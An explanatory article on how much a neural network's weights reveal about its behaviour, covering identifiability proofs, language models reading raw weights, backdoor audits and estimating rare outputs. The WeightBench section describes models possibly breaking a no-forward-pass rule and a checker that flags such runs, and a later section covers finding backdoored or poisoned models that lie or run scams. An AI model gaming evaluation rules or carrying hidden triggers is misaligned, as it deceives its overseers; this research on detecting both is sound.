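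The researchers also proved that choosing each input based on earlier outputs can be exponentially more efficient than fixing them all in advance. Their proof uses languages like those in the experiment, with k letters and M possible counts for each letter after the first. Given a string, a program lists the letters that may come next, or returns nothing if no valid string begins that way. The task is to identify the program's language.

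Someone who sees each answer before choosing the next input can start with one a and one b, add the letter that the program allows, submit the longer string, and continue until the program returns nothing. For k letters with M possible counts each, this takes roughly M × (k − 1) inputs. Someone who has to choose every input in advance cannot learn the count of the last letter without guessing all the earlier counts correctly, because a wrong guess returns nothing. Their list must cover every combination of earlier counts, which takes about M^(k−1) inputs. For ten letters with six possible counts each, that is about ten million inputs, compared with about 60 for someone who sees each answer.

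For other sets of functions, seeing the answers does not help. Suppose each function in a set returns its input unchanged, except for one number, different for each function, for which it returns 0. Any answer other than 0 rules out only one function, so identifying one of n functions can take n − 1 inputs with either approach, which is the most that any set of n different functions needs.

### How many test inputs determine a function

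A set of n known functions is finite, but a network's weights can take infinitely many values. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove that a finite number of outputs can still determine the function if the network is analytic, meaning that near every point a power series gives its output exactly. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or sine activations are analytic, and so is the attention calculation in transformers.

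For an analytic family of networks with q weights and biases, almost any 2q + 1 test inputs are enough to distinguish any two networks that compute different functions. A pair of networks has 2q weights and biases in total, so the set of pairs with different functions has at most 2q dimensions. Requiring the two outputs to match on a test input typically removes one dimension from this set. After 2q inputs only isolated pairs can remain, and one more input removes those. Similarly, n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n.

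Sarangi and colleagues also prove that a large enough predictor can use these outputs to approximate any continuous property of the function, as long as weights and inputs stay within fixed limits. In general, the number of inputs cannot be much lower, because they show that a whole range of choices of 2q − 2 inputs fails for some sine networks.

A simple example shows why no finite set of test inputs can identify every ReLU network. With three hidden units, a ReLU network can draw a triangle of height and half-width ε around a point c and output zero everywhere else:

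ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε)

Suppose the test inputs are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. Two triangles centred at 0.575, with heights of 0.02 and 0.01, are both zero at all 21 inputs but differ in between. However many test inputs there are, a narrower triangle can fit between them.

An analytic function cannot be exactly zero over an interval unless it is zero everywhere, but it can be so close to zero that the difference has no practical use. A tanh network with two hidden units can output nearly 1 between 0.56 and 0.59 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at 0.55 and 0.60. A computer using standard 64-bit arithmetic may return exactly 0 for this network at all 21 test inputs. The theorem requires only 15 inputs for a network with seven weights and biases, but it assumes exact outputs.

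Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with weights in a bounded range, if enough test inputs are drawn at random from some distribution, then with high probability any network that matches the target on all of them also matches it on nearly all other inputs from that distribution. The number of test inputs needed grows roughly as L × q × ln q, where L is the number of layers and q is the number of weights and biases. For a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, q is 33. By their formula, about 760,000 random inputs are then enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the two networks differ on at most 1% of inputs. Far fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee does not cover inputs from another distribution.

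### Recording the hidden layers

Researchers need fewer test inputs if they also record the activations in every hidden layer. For the small ReLU network, the guarantee then requires about 220,000 inputs instead of 760,000. The drop is much larger for tanh and other analytic activation functions that never give the same value twice, where one more input than the number of units in the widest layer is enough to recover almost any weight setting exactly.

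The method works through the network one layer at a time. Inverting the tanh gives each unit's weighted sum, and the recorded activations of the previous layer are the inputs to that sum. Each test input therefore gives one linear equation for the unit's weights and bias. A unit with 32 incoming weights and a bias has 33 unknowns, so 33 test inputs are typically enough to solve for them.

A tanh network with 32 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output has 2,145 weights and biases. The theorem for final outputs therefore requires 4,291 test inputs, while recording the hidden units as well reduces this to 33. Each of those 33 runs produces 65 numbers instead of one, for a total of 2,145, the same as the number of weights and biases. The recordings amount to the weights in another form, so they reduce the number of runs but not the length of the description. They also require access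 to the network's hidden units.

Attention allows a similar shortcut. A single-token input can attend only to itself, so the attention pattern has no effect and the output reveals what the head passes on. Longer inputs then reveal the pattern. For a stack of attention layers without the other parts of a transformer, d(2h + 1) + 1 well-chosen test inputs are enough, where d is the number of components in each input and h is the number of heads per layer. This formula gives 21 for an experiment with d = 4 and h = 2. In that experiment, fitting a copy to the hidden recordings succeeded with nine test inputs, while fitting one to the final outputs alone took about 31.

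Sarangi and colleagues built these ideas into a predictor, HiddenProbe, which learns its test inputs and records the outputs of every layer. For ordinary layered networks, it treats each hidden layer as an unordered set of units. This is simpler than handling reorderings in the weights, because reordering a layer's units changes two weight matrices at once. The comparison below excludes predictors that both read the weights and run the network.

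| Target | Best weight reader | Outputs only (ProbeGen) | HiddenProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit drawn | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Clothing drawn | 80.8% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 picture drawn | 38.8% | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with augmented data | 63.4% | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| Accuracy on MNIST (τ) | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (τ) | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| Accuracy on SVHN (τ) | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.957 |
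| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, one architecture (τ) | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, varied architectures (τ) | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| Small transformers, MNIST (τ) | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Small transformers, news articles (τ) | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.916 |

HiddenProbe beat the output-only method on every task when both had the same number of adjustable weights, and it often matched that method with only half as many test inputs. Its lead over weight readers was less consistent. One weight reader beat it on the augmented pictures, and the difference on the news transformers was about as large as the uncertainty.

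Weight readers also beat the output-only method on four of the eleven tasks, including both sets of transformers. On SVHN this was due mainly to one reader, since most of the others scored between 0.81 and 0.87. Many of the scores for other methods come from their original papers, so differences in tuning may explain some of the smaller gaps.

### Large language models

Nearly all of these networks were tiny. The transformers in the HiddenProbe tests had two blocks with 32 components per token, and Sarangi and colleagues leave language models to future work. For a model with a trillion weights, 2q + 1 is about two trillion test inputs. Reading the weights is also hard at that scale, because graph readers process every unit as a separate item. Herrmann and colleagues expect running a network to scale better than reading its weights, but they tested only small recurrent networks.

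The theorem for final outputs also assumes that test inputs can vary continuously. Many of the test inputs for the MNIST transformers were lists of numbers fed directly into the network, which need not correspond to any real picture. A chatbot's user can send only tokens, and usually sees sampled text instead of exact probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and the theorem does not specify how many of them would be enough.

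Researchers trained these predictors on thousands of comparable networks whose accuracy or task they already knew. Few organisations could train thousands of large language models. Giving many copies of one model a little further training would take less compute, but a predictor that worked on those copies might fail on a model from another family. Unterthiner and colleagues' predictor similarly did much worse on the residual networks.

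The properties being predicted were also much simpler than most questions about a chatbot. A predictor that ranks networks by accuracy does not identify which questions a network will get wrong. If a chatbot behaves normally except after one secret password, running it is like running the functions with secret numbers, because each ordinary answer rules out only one possibility. None of these experiments tested whether a predictor that reads weights could find such a password.

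## Language models that read raw weights

The weight readers in the model-zoo experiments return a number or a label, and each needs thousands of similar networks as examples. A language model can answer in words, and it might need fewer examples because it already contains a good deal of knowledge about how people build and train networks. In 2026 several teams gave language models the weights of other networks and asked what those networks do. Most of the results appeared as preprints, a working note and a blog post, so few outside experts have checked them.

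### Simulating a transformer from its weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) first trained a language model to predict the output of small transformers, given a transformer's weights and an input. The language model was Qwen 2.5 3B, an Alibaba model with three billion weights. Each transformer had one layer and about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors, and had learned an arbitrary assignment of tokens to ten classes.

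The researchers split each weight matrix into rows, converted each row into a vector the size of a Qwen token embedding, and added a tag identifying its matrix. Each training step used a different target, so Qwen could not memorise any of them. They first trained Qwen on a single operation, multiplying a weight matrix by a vector. Accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance level, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. Without the tags, Qwen never learned the operation because it could not distinguish the weights from the vector.

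The next task was a whole block of the transformer:

h_out = h + W2 × GELU(W1 × h)

Here h is the vector that enters the block, W1 and W2 are weight matrices, and GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When Qwen had to predict the result in one forward pass, its accuracy rose no higher than 45%. It had learned to use h and ignore the weights, and a classifier that used only h reached 45.1%. The block adds what it computes to an unchanged copy of h, so much of the answer can be predicted from h alone.

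Kabra and colleagues then split the computation between Qwen and ordinary code. For each forward pass of the target, Qwen made five passes, and in each it multiplied one weight matrix by a vector. The code did everything in between, including the GELU, the additions and part of the attention calculation. Accuracy on transformers that Qwen had not seen in training rose to 99.0%.

Qwen received the target's weights in both versions. Splitting the work would not have helped if Qwen had been unable to get usable numbers from the weights, because each of the five steps depends on doing so. With the split, Qwen no longer had to multiply, apply the GELU, and use the result in the next multiplication, all within one pass. A language model that couldn't chain these operations could only multiply and add, so on Network A the two hidden sums would cancel and its answer would always be 0.

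The success in five passes is stronger evidence than the failure in one, because this training method led Qwen to a shortcut that another method might have avoided. Training was also sensitive to the learning rate, and cutting it to a third kept Qwen from learning the single multiplication. Even at 99%, Qwen is not a practical predictor, because code did the chaining and each pass through Qwen takes billions of multiplications, while running the target takes several thousand. Kabra and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could work with weights at all.

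### Naming the game

Larger models can extract some information from weights without special training. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT reported this in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post that Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* dates to 2 November 2026. They pasted the weights of small game-playing networks into a prompt for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, and Astra named the games without code or any way to run the networks.

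Other experiments in the post gave Astra much more help. In the most widely reported one, Astra could write Python code and run the small Qwen model it was editing. It changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This result does not show what Astra can achieve by reading weights alone. The edit worked mainly by stopping the model from repeating itself and taught it no new mathematics. The MIT team ran most conditions only once, but Root.cz notes that they published complete logs, so others can check what Astra did.

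Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated several of the tests at the Alan Turing Institute in London over three days, starting the day after the post appeared. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each read four game networks three times, again with no code and no forward passes, and both named the right game all 12 times. When the team shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, keeping the same values, both models did no better than chance. The correct answers therefore depended on how the weights were arranged and could not have come from the wording of the prompt or the size of the network.

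The shuffled networks were also a useful check on weaker models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 cases, but also in 4 of 14 cases with shuffled weights. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Willison (2026), a software developer, reported that the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B could interpret weights on a laptop. In the Turing team's larger test, that model named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 for shuffled weights, so it got some information from the weights, but not reliably.

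The first layer of these networks contains most of the information needed for the answer. Each network's input is a grid of 10 × 10 cells with several channels, such as one for obstacles and one for rewards, and the prompt explains what the channels mean. Every first-layer weight therefore corresponds to a known cell and a known kind of object. Gradient descent changes such a weight in proportion to the input that it multiplies. If no obstacle ever appears in a cell, the obstacle input for that cell is always 0 and its weight keeps its small starting value. A map of the weights' sizes therefore shows roughly where each kind of object appeared during training. Sean Goedecke, whose blog post Goworek and colleagues cite, drew such maps with a few lines of code. Breakout's paddle along the bottom row and the maze in Pac-Man are easy to see in them.

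Such a map reflects the training games more than it shows how the network chooses its moves. The weights for cells that stay empty do not affect play, because the network always multiplies them by zero. Someone predicting moves could ignore these weights, but they help make the layout visible.

### Three new games

To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, and they designed the other two. Astra read the best network for each game three times, without code or forward passes.

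| Game | What Astra found | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent hits a mole by choosing "do nothing" | The nine holes, the danger in some of them, and the game's name in all three runs | That "do nothing" hits the mole |
| An asteroid that falls past bullets onto a moving spaceship | The hazards, the moving goal on the bottom row, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the bullets; it called the game Frogger in all three runs |
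| A shooter that stays on the middle row and fires up or down | The positions of the agent and its targets | In two of three runs, that "up" and "down" fire; in all three, that missed shots wrap around the screen |

The team had also shown Astra a much less trained Whac-A-Mole network that used only six holes. Astra identified the same six, although it mistook the game for a treasure hunt. This is good evidence that it was reading the layout rather than recalling one.

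Some of the missing facts may not have been in the weights, since a network that chooses the asteroid's moves has to avoid bullets but does not need to represent who fired them. The mistake about Whac-A-Mole matters more for prediction because it concerns the network's own choices. Astra reported that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it and avoids the "do nothing" action. A forecaster relying on this description would expect the agent to walk to the right hole, but would then mispredict the decisive move.

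In one of three runs on the network that plays the shooter, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the agent, because the agent never leaves its row and yet the weights for these actions are strong and specialised. It suggested with 64% confidence that they fire at targets above and below. This inference from the weights alone was correct, but the other two runs did not reach it.

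### Turning weights back into a program

Astra can also write networks. The Turing team asked it three times for a network that plays Breakout, each time with no code and only one reply, and the networks it produced scored 514, 550 and 307. The MIT team's network had scored 517. It had just 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486 and used six of the 32 units in its first layer.

Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate one of these written networks into Python. Each worked alone, with the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network, any of its layers, or the game. Nothing enforced this rule, but another AI agent later checked for breaches and found none. Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

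Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. Over 1,000 games, the network and both programs each had an average score of 502.9. The two translations also described the network's workings in the same way. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks.

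Each model made one translation of this network, but the result did not depend on the network playing well or on the models knowing the game. The two models translated weaker Breakout networks by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5; these networks scored 336, 14 and 1. The translations again matched the networks in every tested state, including their mistakes. When the team withheld all information about the game, both models still reproduced the outputs of Astra's network and worked out that its inputs form a 10 × 10 grid.

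The size of the weights helps to explain why this works. Suppose a tanh unit receives the number of columns between the paddle and where the ball will land. If its weight is 200, the unit outputs 1 whether the ball will land one column or five columns to the right, −1 for any distance to the left, and 0 if the paddle is already in place. A reader can replace the unit with the rule "if the ball will land to the right, move right" and lose nothing. If the weight is 0.08, the outputs for one, two and three columns to the right are about 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24. The unit's effect on the move then depends on what the other units contribute, so no single rule can replace it.

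Astra's network is switch-like, with weights of 200 to 1,000 into its decision units. By contrast, a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) had almost no zero weights, and its weights had a median size of 0.08 and a maximum size below 9. Opus's network is between the two. Some of its decision weights are only 3 or −3, and its translation into rules is exact only for boards that can occur in a real game, whereas the translation of Astra's network is also exact for impossible boards.

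The more basic reason is that a short program existed before the weights did. Astra designed a few rules and expressed them as 815 numbers, so a reader who looks for rules will find them. A trained network's forward pass is also a program that reproduces the network exactly, but training doesn't guarantee a shorter one, because gradient descent selects for correct outputs and not for weights that a few rules could summarise. Some trained networks do follow compact procedures, such as those that add numbers on a clock face, but researchers have to establish this case by case. Language models had written all four networks that the Turing team translated.

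When a task has no simple rules, a list of rules can miss much of what a trained network computes. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier, without code or pictures. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for matching each picture to the most similar average digit and 96.7% for a trained network of the same architecture. The trained network computes a great deal that Astra did not manage to express as rules and compile into weights. A reader of that network would have to recover this from the weights, and rules only as good as Astra's would describe a much worse classifier.

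### Reading or recognising?

A model can also name a network's task correctly because it recognises a familiar set-up. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tried to separate this recognition from reading the weights by using networks whose inputs were explained less fully than those of the game networks. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five image datasets and gave Opus 5.5 every weight as text. The prompt identified the inputs only as red, green and blue and did not name the classes. Opus had no code and could not run the networks. Ahmed tried most configurations only once.

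Opus correctly named CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, for the first two networks, with 90% and 92% confidence. As evidence, it correctly pointed out that the signs of the last layer's weights separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are vehicles in CIFAR-10's standard order, from outputs 2 to 7, which are animals.

Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs so that the vehicles became outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left its accuracy unchanged. In a single run, Opus correctly identified the new group, which it could have done only from the weights. But it named the outputs in the standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong. For example, it took the outputs for automobiles and trucks to be those for deer and horses. A forecaster using its description would know which outputs tend to go together, but would expect output 4 for a picture of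 a deer, although the network uses that output for cars.

Opus also tended to guess well-known datasets when the true one was obscure. It named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained to classify fast food, and it mistook Japanese characters for MNIST's handwritten digits. It described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of CIFAR-10 animals. In that network, Opus found a feature that responded to green and favoured one output, and it concluded that the output meant "frog" when it meant "trees".

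But recognition doesn't explain all of Opus's results. The prompts for CIFAR-10 and the Japanese characters had identical wording, and the networks had the same shape, yet Opus described colour photographs in one case and grey strokes in the other. It also worked out that some networks had stopped training after about three steps, because their stored running variances were near 0.729. The running variance starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so if the new measurements are close to zero, it is about 0.9³ = 0.729 after three steps.

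Ahmed concludes that Opus does accurate arithmetic near a network's inputs and outputs and then fills in the meaning from memory. The result from the renumbered network is strong evidence for this, but it comes from one run with one model. Opus also had no calculator, and following 125,000 weights by hand through several layers may be too hard for any reader. Opus's failure to trace them does not show that a model with better tools would fail.

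### Reading with code but without running the network

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has ten weight-reading tasks, in which a language model may analyse weights with code but may not run any forward passes. In some tasks, the model must identify the environment a small network learned in. In others, it must find the attention heads that copy earlier text, or identify a concept that a network picked up in further training.

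A ban on forward passes is hard to enforce, because a forward pass is only arithmetic, and permitted analyses can use more arithmetic than a forward pass does. The researchers therefore track how each program uses the weights. Their software flags a program if it multiplies activations by a weight matrix, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by another weight matrix. In a test with 29 ways of cheating, it flagged 28, and the surrounding security system blocked the other one. The researchers also rotate and reorder the networks' internal units in ways that leave the function unchanged, so that a language model cannot succeed by remembering where things are in a public network.

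Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend mainly on the accuracy of the answers:

| Model | Reading score | Runs per task | Runs withheld for review, all tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 | 1 | 7 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 2 | 11 of 77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 | 2 | 7 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 | 2 | 1 of 77 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 | 1 | 13 of 42 |

The software withholds any run that may have broken a rule and scores it 0 until a person reviews it. Nobody had reviewed the withheld runs when the results appeared, so the scores are lower bounds. With ten tasks and two runs each, one withheld run can lower a reading score by 0.05, which is more than the gap between Haiku and Sonnet. Withheld runs are less likely to explain GPT-6.1-sol's lead, although that lead is based on a single run per task.

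These tasks involve identifying a property of a network or locating one of its parts, not predicting its output on a given input. The models did much worse on another part of WeightBench, where they had to judge whether a small edit could bring out a skill that a network seems to lack or whether the network never learned it. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing gives, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26.

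### Looking for a hidden password

A backdoor is a secret password that changes a chatbot's behaviour. Ordinary tests rarely reveal backdoors, so reading the weights would be most valuable for finding them. Kabra and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen to answer 17 set questions about small transformers, such as whether one pathway through the attention weights was unusually strong. Qwen answered without using code or running the target network. Its training examples included damaged and distorted networks but none with a backdoor. The researchers combined its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score.

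They measured the score by the chance that a random network with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For a standard backdoor, Qwen averaged 0.93 over five runs. On a mixed set of four types it reached 0.81, and the researchers compared it with two simple statistics:

| Type of backdoor | Overall size of the weights | Statistics of the attention weights | Qwen |
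|---|---|---|---|
| Password in first place | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| The same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Password in last place | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Very weak backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistics detect the standard backdoor slightly better than Qwen, but do no better than guessing on the last two types. Qwen is useful on all four types, but still makes too many mistakes for routine use. At the setting that catches 94% of standard backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would actually have one.

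Learning to simulate transformers did not make Qwen a better detector overall. A copy trained first on simulation scored 0.73 on the mixed set, compared with 0.81 for a copy without that training. The simulation-trained copy did better on the standard backdoor but no better than guessing on the very weak one. Calculating a network's outputs and noticing odd weights are different skills, and practising one can interfere with the other.

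Goworek and colleagues tried the same kind of audit on small but real language models with 190 million weights. They gave Astra the weights of two models as text files, with no code and no forward passes, and told it that one model was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been part of training from the start. When the poison was added in a short extra round of training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

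In the ten successful runs, Astra found a few rare tokens whose vectors had clearly been changed by training in one model but still looked freshly initialised in the other. Astra concluded that these tokens were the password, but they had probably come from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. As with the game networks, Astra had detected traces of the training data, and it needed the clean model for comparison.

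Harder cases gave weaker results. The team trained four small add-ons for another Qwen model, two with harmless personalities and two that made it lie or run a scam. Astra identified the harmful one in 23 of 32 comparisons, which is better than guessing, but with only four add-ons, the comparisons repeated the same few differences. When the harmful add-on had a backdoor triggered by a keyword, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at the lower reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at the higher one. It did not find the keyword or describe what it triggered in any of those 64 attempts.

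## Calculating average outputs from weights without running the network

Researchers can sometimes use mathematics to estimate a network's average output over a known distribution of inputs directly from its weights. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. Sampling is hard to beat because it works for any network and requires no understanding of it.

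### The average output of Network A

When Network A's inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its output averages 2/√π, or about 1.128. We got this number earlier from the distance sentence, but we can also calculate it from the weights, one hidden unit at a time. The first unit's weighted sum, x1 − x2, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1² + (−1)² = 2. When z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, ReLU(z) averages σ/√(2π). Here σ = √2, so the first unit's average is 1/√π, or about 0.564. The second unit has the same average, and the two add up to 2/√π.

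Sampling only approximates this number. Network A's output has a standard deviation of 0.85, so the mean of N runs has a standard error of 0.85/√N:

| Random inputs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00085 |

Each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many runs. The calculation takes about a dozen operations, roughly as many as one run.

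The calculation is easy because a weighted sum of bell-curve inputs also follows a bell curve. The hidden values do not, since half of them are zero, and this makes the calculation harder in deeper networks. Suppose we feed Network A's output y into one more unit, g = ReLU(y − 2), which is active only when the inputs differ by more than 2. To find the average of g, we need the full distribution of y, not just its mean.

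To estimate the average of g, we can start with the variance of y. Each hidden unit has a variance of 0.682. The covariance of the two units is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. At least one unit is always zero, so their product is always zero and the covariance is 0 − 0.564² = −0.318. The variance of y is therefore 0.682 + 0.682 − 2 × 0.318 = 0.727. If y followed a bell curve with this mean and variance, g would average 0.068. The true average is higher, at 0.101, because y is never negative and has a long tail of large values.

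### Cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution in increasing detail. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the average cubed difference from the mean, which is positive when the long tail is on the right. The joint cumulant of a group of variables is the average of their product, minus the contributions from every way of splitting the group into smaller groups. For two variables, this is the covariance. A bell curve's cumulants beyond the second are all zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

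The third cumulant of y is 0.617. The first correction for it raises the estimate for g by 0.034 to 0.102, close to the true value of 0.101.

Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to wide networks with many layers. Their method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order K of cumulants to track, and start with those of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
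2. At each table of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer. This step is exact for the tracked cumulants, as it was for the variance of y.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it well where the weighted sums usually fall. Use a truncated formula to calculate the cumulants of the results.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and report the first cumulant of each output.

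The method uses every weight without running any input through the network. It keeps only a summary of the activations, so it is a form of coarse-graining that starts from a complete description of the network.

A simple version of this procedure fails because it treats a unit's covariance with itself like its covariance with other units. The formula in the third step adds up powers of the covariance between two units. In a random network 256 units wide, two different units typically have a covariance of about 1/16, and its cube is about 1/4,000, so the higher powers add little. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which is about 1, so its higher powers do not shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated units separately. When K is odd, they also track one total from the next order, such as the sum of all variances when K is 1. Without these two adjustments, the method's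 error stopped falling as the networks became wider.

### Where the calculation beats sampling

Wu and colleagues tested networks with random weights, as they are before training. The networks had 4 to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, the researchers ran about 17 billion random inputs through the networks. These are the results for the best versions of the method at a width of 256:

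| Hidden layers | Average squared error, compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than sampling's once K reaches 4 |

A squared error 1,000 times smaller means a typical error about 32 times smaller. Choosing sample points that cover the inputs more evenly than random ones improved sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

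The researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of one run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If this is right, doubling the depth multiplies the bound by 16 when K is 4, and doubling the width as well cancels the increase. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

They also proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, their best method reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width, provided that ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The saving grows with the width, but the proof doesn't establish how wide a network must be before the method is faster than sampling.

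Wu and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method was often slower than sampling on a real computer, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

### Rare outputs

Sampling is weakest when the average is the probability of a rare event. For an event with probability p, the relative standard error from N runs is about 1/√(Np). Estimating Network A's one-in-65-million chance of an output above 8 to within 10% would take about 6.5 billion runs. Wu and Hilton point out that an estimate of zero from too few runs does not show whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

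Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events by replacing the final ReLU of a random network with a threshold that outputs 1 if a unit's weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its error was less than 30% of the true probability. Sampling with that many runs would have had a typical error of about ten times the probability, much worse than guessing zero. The method was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probability fell to about two in a hundred million.

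Knowing a system's structure can save much more computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs can roughly estimate the three probabilities, while observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But this estimate depends heavily on independence. If the same rare input triggers all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

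A similar assumption causes errors in estimates for trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* introduced several ways to estimate how often a small transformer outputs a chosen target token. One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the target token, then corrects the estimate for having searched. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no such inputs, so the estimate is zero.

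Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on n inputs and records the final activations. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so a thousand runs give a million artificial activations. The method treats the two parts as independent, although it has only removed the correlation between them. Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events.

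Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common ones. It starts with artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones. It keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, moves the copies slightly, and repeats. If a tenth survive each round, nine rounds correspond to a probability of 10⁻⁹. The estimate can be wrong if the fitted distribution doesn't match the real one.

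When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat quadratic logit decomposition on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. An engineer checking for disasters might prefer that bias, but might not if they have to investigate every alarm.

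Both activation methods use the model's weights but also need activations from real runs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the earlier work, reports that methods with access to the model's internals beat plain sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it could study the errors mathematically.

### The difficulty with trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because each weighted sum combines many small, mostly unrelated contributions, so it closely follows a bell curve. Training can make these contributions depend on one another in ways that affect the output. A few high-order cumulants may then be large, and a method that tracks only the low orders would miss them.

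Results on networks in training are modest so far. Gradient descent can use cumulant propagation's estimate in place of sampled errors because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights. Using this method, Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. It learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the method's assumptions are less accurate for a partly trained network.

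*Competing with sampling* also reports progress on very wide networks with one hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. The researchers did not expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, so they planned to supply extra information about the network's structure. As of 2025, they had found an efficient way to do the final sum only when the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input.

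Average outputs are hard to estimate for deep networks, even random ones. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to estimate the average activations of random networks within a fixed number of operations. Entrants could use sampling, calculation or both, so the contest tests which works best. It began with networks 256 units wide and 8 hidden layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the two later phases used networks 256 wide and 32 deep, then 1,024 wide and 16 deep, and final entries are due by 17 October 2026. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that designing good methods of this kind for trained networks is hard even when the networks are tiny.

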